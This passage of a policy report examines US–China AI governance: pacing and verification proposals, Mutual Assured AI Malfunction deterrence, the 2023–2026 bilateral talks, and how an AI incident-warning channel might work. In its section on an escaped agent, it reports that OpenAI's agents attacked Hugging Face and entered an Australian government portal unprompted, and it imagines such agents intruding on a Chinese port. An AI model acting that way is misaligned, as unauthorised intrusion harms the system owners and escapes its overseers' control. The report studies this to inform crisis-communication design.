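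Countries other than the United States and China have better reasons to pool their resources. The Korea Times reports that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%, so all countries outside the top two have about 10% between them. A joint laboratory with that much compute might do valuable safety research, and its members would have more influence over standards, but it could not slow down the United States or China.

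### Preparation without commitment

The Institute for Progress proposes that the United States get ready to pace AI without deciding to do it. It makes 23 recommendations, which include the following:

- The government's testing centre, CAISI, would get at least $84 million a year and lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology.
- The consortium would set up test sites for AI hardware and have a fully verifiable data centre built.
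- Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other country's help.
- The United States would use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures.

Pacing would follow an "if-then" rule. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm, and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to safety research or to useful products. Even under this rule, AI might improve much faster than it does today. People who disagree about how fast AI will progress could accept the same rule, because those who expect little acceleration would expect the rule never to apply.

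The threshold would need a measurement that both governments accept. In August 2026, Anthropic's tests suggested that its recent models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. If a treaty had been in force, American and Chinese officials could each have chosen the result that suited them. Agreeing on the tests beforehand is useful preparation that takes little effort.

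One reader of Fist and Khan's article objected that their plan also calls for extending the American lead, which seems to mean speeding up the work that pacing would slow. Many of the measures for extending the lead, such as tighter chip controls and better protection of weights, hold rivals back without improving American models. But the list also includes more electricity and data centres in the United States, which would probably speed up American development. Chinese officials reading the whole list could reasonably wonder whether the United States was preparing for an agreement or a longer race.

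Both countries would still gain from the verification research, which commits neither to any limit. Underground nuclear tests show what can happen when such research starts too late to help negotiators. The weakness of this research is that governments may keep preparing when they should be acting. The Center for American Progress (2026) wants the dialogue to address loss of control directly, so that the two governments would at least discuss the purpose of the preparation.

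### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a way to restrain both countries without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to achieve AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded.

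If a state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. They could move on to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. A state that expected this response would have little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the relationship between the major powers already resembles mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), because data centres are easy to attack and no state would willingly let a rival become dominant.

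*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that a state can stop a rival's project this way only if it detects the project in time. A government that can't see what its rival is doing may miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project.

The two sides would also need to know what provokes an attack, because a threat works badly when the country it is aimed at doesn't know what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that improve AI with little human involvement, but companies are automating their research gradually. American officials might regard a laboratory whose models do 60% of the research as an ordinary business, while Chinese officials might think this was their last chance to act.

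The third requirement is that a limited attack does not escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain their possible responses in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But an American president might not see an attack on American data centres as limited, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The attack might also achieve little, because if copies of the weights survived elsewhere, the company could resume work in a few months and the rival country would have to attack again.

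This makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. A country with missile submarines can wait out a crisis because it can still retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a country has to sabotage its rival's project before it is finished, so waiting is dangerous. The leader has good reason to hide its best projects, bury its data centres and finish quickly, which makes the other side more nervous. Supporters can fairly reply that the temptation to sabotage exists with or without the theory, and that clear warnings are safer than surprise.

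MAIM's main attraction is that neither government has to sign anything. It favours the country that is behind, since the leader has the project most worth sabotaging. The leader might then prefer an agreement to the constant risk of attack. The halt treaty combines an agreement with the threat of sabotage by letting its members disrupt a project that breaks the rules. Its thresholds and inspectors would clarify much of what a threat alone leaves unclear, but the treaty would not make a strike on the United States or China any less dangerous.

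### The proposals compared

The last column assumes that the United States is ahead and that the two governments see the dangers of AI roughly as they do now.

| Proposal | What triggers the limit | Who must join | Who checks | After a breach | Would each side gain by signing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations; banned research | United States and China first, then nearly everyone | Both countries and a shared technical body | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Neither, unless it comes to see catastrophe as likely |
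| Plan A | Runaway automated AI research | United States and China | Each other's auditors | The other side finds out and can resume | China perhaps; the United States probably not |
| Amodei's pacing | Progress that outruns safety work; measure not settled | American companies, then China | Embedded evaluators; international checks not settled | Publicity, or penalties if Congress creates them | The United States perhaps; China has little reason to |
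| Red lines | A named use or behaviour | United States and China at least | Model testers and accident investigators | Depends on the agreement | Both on biological weapons; neither on cyberattacks |
| Agency like the IAEA | A capability or compute threshold | Most countries, including both leaders | International inspectors | Report to a political body | China perhaps; the present US government no |
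| Laboratory like CERN | Advanced work outside the shared laboratory | Both leaders, if it is to end the race | Members and staff | Loss of access | China yes; the United States probably not |
| Preparation | Nothing yet; an "if-then" threshold later | Nobody has to; China's help would be useful | Researchers testing the methods | No obligation to break | Both, modestly |
| MAIM | A visible bid for dominance | Nobody | Intelligence agencies | Sabotage, possibly war | No signature needed; it favours China |

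## What the US–China talks have produced

Official talks between the United States and China have produced no limits on AI models. Since 2023 the two governments have agreed to keep talking, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to Treasury Secretary Bessent, they have also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. None of these commitments is legally binding, and the two governments have often described the same meeting differently.

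| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 | Address the risks of advanced AI through government talks | Set up a government dialogue on AI |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised Chinese misuse of AI | Objected to American technology restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | At first only spoken remarks, including a promised "protocol" | The leaders agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI |
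| Washington, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" dialogue, next exchange by November; incident channel | AI dialogue, next exchange in November; incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken remarks: humans involved in major military decisions; "joint guardrails" | AI should always remain under human control |

### From California to Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks on AI at their summit in Woodside in November 2023. The American summary of the meeting tied the talks to safety and the risks of advanced AI, while the Chinese summary listed them among several areas of cooperation.

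The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 with different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. China seemed to treat the dialogue more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier treated climate talks. Each side used the meeting to complain about the other. They issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration never held a second round. Brookings partly blames the composition of the delegations and wants both countries to send technical experts along with senior officials.

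In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written summaries in nearly the same words. The commitment required little new from Washington, because the United States, Britain and France had already stated the same policy in 2022. It also doesn't rule out using AI to analyse the warning data that a president relies on, so a human could control the decision but still base it on a machine's mistake.

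### Two summits in 2026

After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US government at first issued no similar statement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* takes this as an early sign that the two bureaucracies were not equally ready. Bessent did promise a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24.

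On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. China's Commerce Ministry counted the meeting as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). National Business Daily reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it as part of the regular trade consultations.

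On 26 September, the week Xi's state visit to Washington ended, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) contains the Chinese text, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American one. The two texts match on substance, but the White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial, but it isn't encouraging that the two accounts of the agreement differ even on this.

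The Chinese text also covers a separate memorandum on military crisis communication, which the two armed forces agreed to conclude "as soon as possible".

Officials on both sides quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

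Holding the AI talks within the trade consultations puts them in the hands of Bessent and He, who meet often and have their leaders' attention, an advantage the Geneva talks lacked. But it also ties the AI talks to the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed, the two men might stop meeting just when each government would find it hardest to believe the other's warning about an AI incident.

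### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

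These are three different rules. The first would cover a ship's defences firing automatically at an incoming missile, which navies have allowed for decades because a human would be too slow. The last might allow a general to launch an operation in the morning and let software choose every target until evening. Being "involved" is also weaker than being in control, since an officer who approves a hundred machine recommendations an hour is involved in all of them but may have little control over them.

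The understanding was not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. This general appeal is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't mention military operations. The Lima commitment is firmer because it concerns one specific decision and both governments wrote it down.

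Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on AI if there are no clear limits on which decisions belong to humans. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard because an outsider watching a strike could not tell how much thought a human had given it.

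Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", a new position for a president who had refused to slow AI down. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiators would write them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

It is unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place, and no decision from it is known. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the session for 27 November, and on 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described it as due that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia.

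### The incident channel

The channel is the most practical result of the talks so far, but the governments have publicly settled little beyond their intention to create it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent thinks either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models.

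| Question | What officials have said | Settled in public? |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | "AI incidents"; the American proposal concerned threats to national security | No |
| Who reports? | Either government, about its own models | Only in outline |
| To whom? | The other government; no office named | No |
| How fast? | "Prompt" warnings | No |
| What does the receiver do? | Nothing | No |
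| What stops a false or withheld report? | Nothing | No |

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. A broad definition would produce so many alerts that officials might ignore them, and companies would resist reporting so much, but a narrow definition could miss a serious incident. One workable trigger for reporting might be any event in which an AI system has entered, or is likely to enter, systems in the other country without permission. A company can usually tell whether that has happened, and it can report the event without revealing how good its model is.

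It is harder to decide whether to share a warning about a theft. If someone stole the weights of an American model that is very good at hacking, China would benefit from a warning. But American officials might suspect China of the theft, and if they were right, the warning would reveal that the company had noticed.

The duty to report seems simple if a company runs its own model, but many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. If a criminal in a third country downloaded Moonshot's K3 and used it to attack an American hospital, Beijing might reasonably say it knew no more than Washington. A duty based on who operates the system would avoid this problem but would not cover most misuse of open models.

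Governments also depend on companies to report AI incidents. In the United States, federal guidance on disclosing them is voluntary, so a company could investigate an incident for several days before anyone in Washington knew about it. A channel that lets governments reach each other in five minutes is of little use if the company takes a week to report the incident. Each country would probably need a domestic rule that sets a short deadline for a first notice, even an incomplete one, and allows more time for the details.

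The receiving government's duties matter as much as the sender's. At a minimum, it could confirm that it had the message, pass the technical details to the organisations at risk and hold off retaliating for a short, agreed period while it checked them. Without such a promise, a company may fear that the other government will only use its warning as evidence for sanctions.

No penalty for lying is likely soon, and one would be hard to design. Governments could make lies easier to discover by requiring each notice to include facts the receiver can check in its own networks. Withheld reports are harder to address because the victim may never notice the intrusion. If it did, its government could raise the case at the next regular meeting, provided the two countries hold such meetings.

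### An escaped agent in a Chinese network

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone instructing them to. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's agents also entered an Australian government data portal. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing cites the case as a reason for the US and Chinese governments to stay in contact.

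Suppose the agents had also entered the network of a Chinese port. The port's engineers would first see an unusually fast and skilful intrusion. Investigators might trace it to computers an American AI company was using. By September, China's minister of state security had publicly named an OpenAI model as a risk to Chinese infrastructure, so the discovery would seem to confirm his fear.

Officials in Beijing could then suspect that the agents had acted on their own, that a criminal had misused the model, or that an American agency had ordered the attack, perhaps because it could pass the attack off as an accident with AI agents. In a quiet month, officials might wait for more evidence, but during a crisis over Taiwan they might assume that the intrusion was meant to stop the port from supplying the navy, and disconnect the port or strike back.

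The list of victims would help Beijing judge whether an attack was an accident. An American agency has little reason to attack an American AI company or an Australian government website, so a scattered set of targets would suggest an accident. But Beijing would have to learn about the other victims quickly, and a careful attacker could include a few friendly targets to make a deliberate attack look accidental.

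In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, researcher Christopher LaRoche writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to send a notice after 90% of accidents, but also during 60% of attacks, to mislead them. A notice should then lower their estimate of the chance of an attack only from 50% to 40%.

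By Fearon's reasoning about costly signals, a better notice would include information that a real attacker would hate to give away, such as a full list of the machines the agents had entered and a way to lock the agents out. If an attacker would send such a notice in only 10% of cases, the estimate would fall to 10%.

A channel would also make silence more alarming. Under the first set of assumptions, Chinese officials who received no notice should raise their estimate of the probability of an attack from 50% to 80%. But the American government might be silent only because OpenAI had not told it yet. If reports reach the government slowly, an accident could therefore look more like an attack with a channel than without one.

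A detailed notice could show that the American government knew about the intrusion at a certain time, and Chinese engineers could check whether the listed machines were affected and whether the activity stopped when the company said it had shut the agents down. But the notice could not prove that no official had ordered the attack, that the company had deleted any data the agents took, or that no copy of the agents was still running somewhere. Logs would help, but the company could edit them or leave some out.

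The problem would be at least as bad if a Chinese laboratory's AI agents were found in an American power company's systems. American agencies have for years accused Chinese state hackers of hiding inside American infrastructure, so few people in Washington would readily accept that it was an accident.

### Earlier channels

The Cuban missile crisis led to the best-known hotline. In October 1962, one of Khrushchev's most important letters took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to connect Washington and Moscow directly, by teleprinter instead of telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate carefully and think before replying. Operators tested the line every hour, so both sides knew it worked and was staffed.

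The US–Soviet hotline was first put to serious use in the Six-Day War of June 1967. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Soviet ships in the area could watch where the aircraft went, and Premier Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt. Johnson's message was about a specific event, it arrived early, and the Soviets could partly check it. A notice about escaped AI agents would also need to be specific, early and at least partly checkable, and making it checkable would be the hardest part.

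A later agreement, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1971, is closer to an incident channel. It required each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The negotiators wrote a definition broad enough to cover events they could not foresee, although a possible nuclear explosion is much easier to recognise than an AI incident.

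The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for how American and Soviet warships behaved around each other, but did not limit how many ships either navy could have. Before the agreement, the two navies' ships had been harassing each other, and some had collided. The agreement prohibited actions such as simulating attacks by aiming guns at the other side's ships, and gave captains signals for explaining their manoeuvres. Naval officers met every year to review incidents, often with photographs, and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Dangerous encounters became much less common.

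That agreement worked largely because both navies wanted it. Each had ships that the other could endanger, each could see what the other did, and the officers at the annual meeting understood the work. AI developers in the two countries could likewise both suffer from an escaped agent, but they mostly cannot see what the other side is doing.

China has a poor record of answering American military calls in a crisis. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In August 2022, China cancelled several military talks to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

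The equipment worked each time. Beijing seems to treat communication partly as something to withhold when it is angry, and Chinese officers may have little authority to speak before political leaders have chosen a position. Some Chinese officials also suspect that a good hotline makes it safer for American forces to operate close to China.

In October 2020, however, General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, reached his Chinese counterpart by phone to say that the United States was not planning an attack, after intelligence suggested that Beijing feared one. An AI warning might be more likely to get through than a call after a collision, because it would give Beijing information it urgently needed rather than start a discussion of blame. It would still have to reach an office staffed at night by people who could act on it, and trade officials may not be suited to that role.

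### Do small agreements lead anywhere?

Sceptics can point out that nobody has defined an incident or a major military operation, that neither commitment includes verification, and that the competition continues as before. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. After the May summit, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* described the new trade institutions as a "management device" that left out AI and advanced chips. The talks have since expanded to include AI, but not chips.

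Events since Shenzhen support the sceptics. On 1 December, China's Commerce Ministry attacked the November rule on remote access to chips and said the US Treasury had no factual basis for sanctioning Chinese AI start-ups, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. Bessent said in an interview that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead.

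Defenders of small agreements usually argue that they build the contacts and habits that larger ones will need. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, quoted by CBS News, thinks that working-level and crisis mechanisms could make the present calm last longer than personal diplomacy alone would. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue that draws on the maritime safety talks the two militaries have held since 1998. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

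The maritime talks are an awkward precedent because Beijing cancelled them, along with other talks, in 2022. When they resumed in 2024, officials did not have to rebuild them from nothing. Small agreements may be useful mainly because they shorten the time needed to repair relations after a break, even though they don't prevent one.

Experts outside government have already done some work that officials could build on if they wanted to define an incident. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) describes a meeting in Dubai in November 2025, where more than 30 Chinese and American participants worked through specific cases and compared what they meant by "loss of control". CISS also complains that Beijing has not publicly set out its aims for the official dialogue, which leaves Washington to write most of the agenda.

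The argument from habit is stronger for the incident channel than for the military understanding. Officials can practise sending alerts, discover that a message reached the wrong office and fix the problem before a real emergency. The military understanding is unwritten, so they can't practise it. The Geneva talks also show that one meeting isn't enough to create a habit. If Trump and Xi want the channel to work, they could use their meeting in Miami to name an office on each side and set a date for the first test message, without having to agree on who is ahead in AI.
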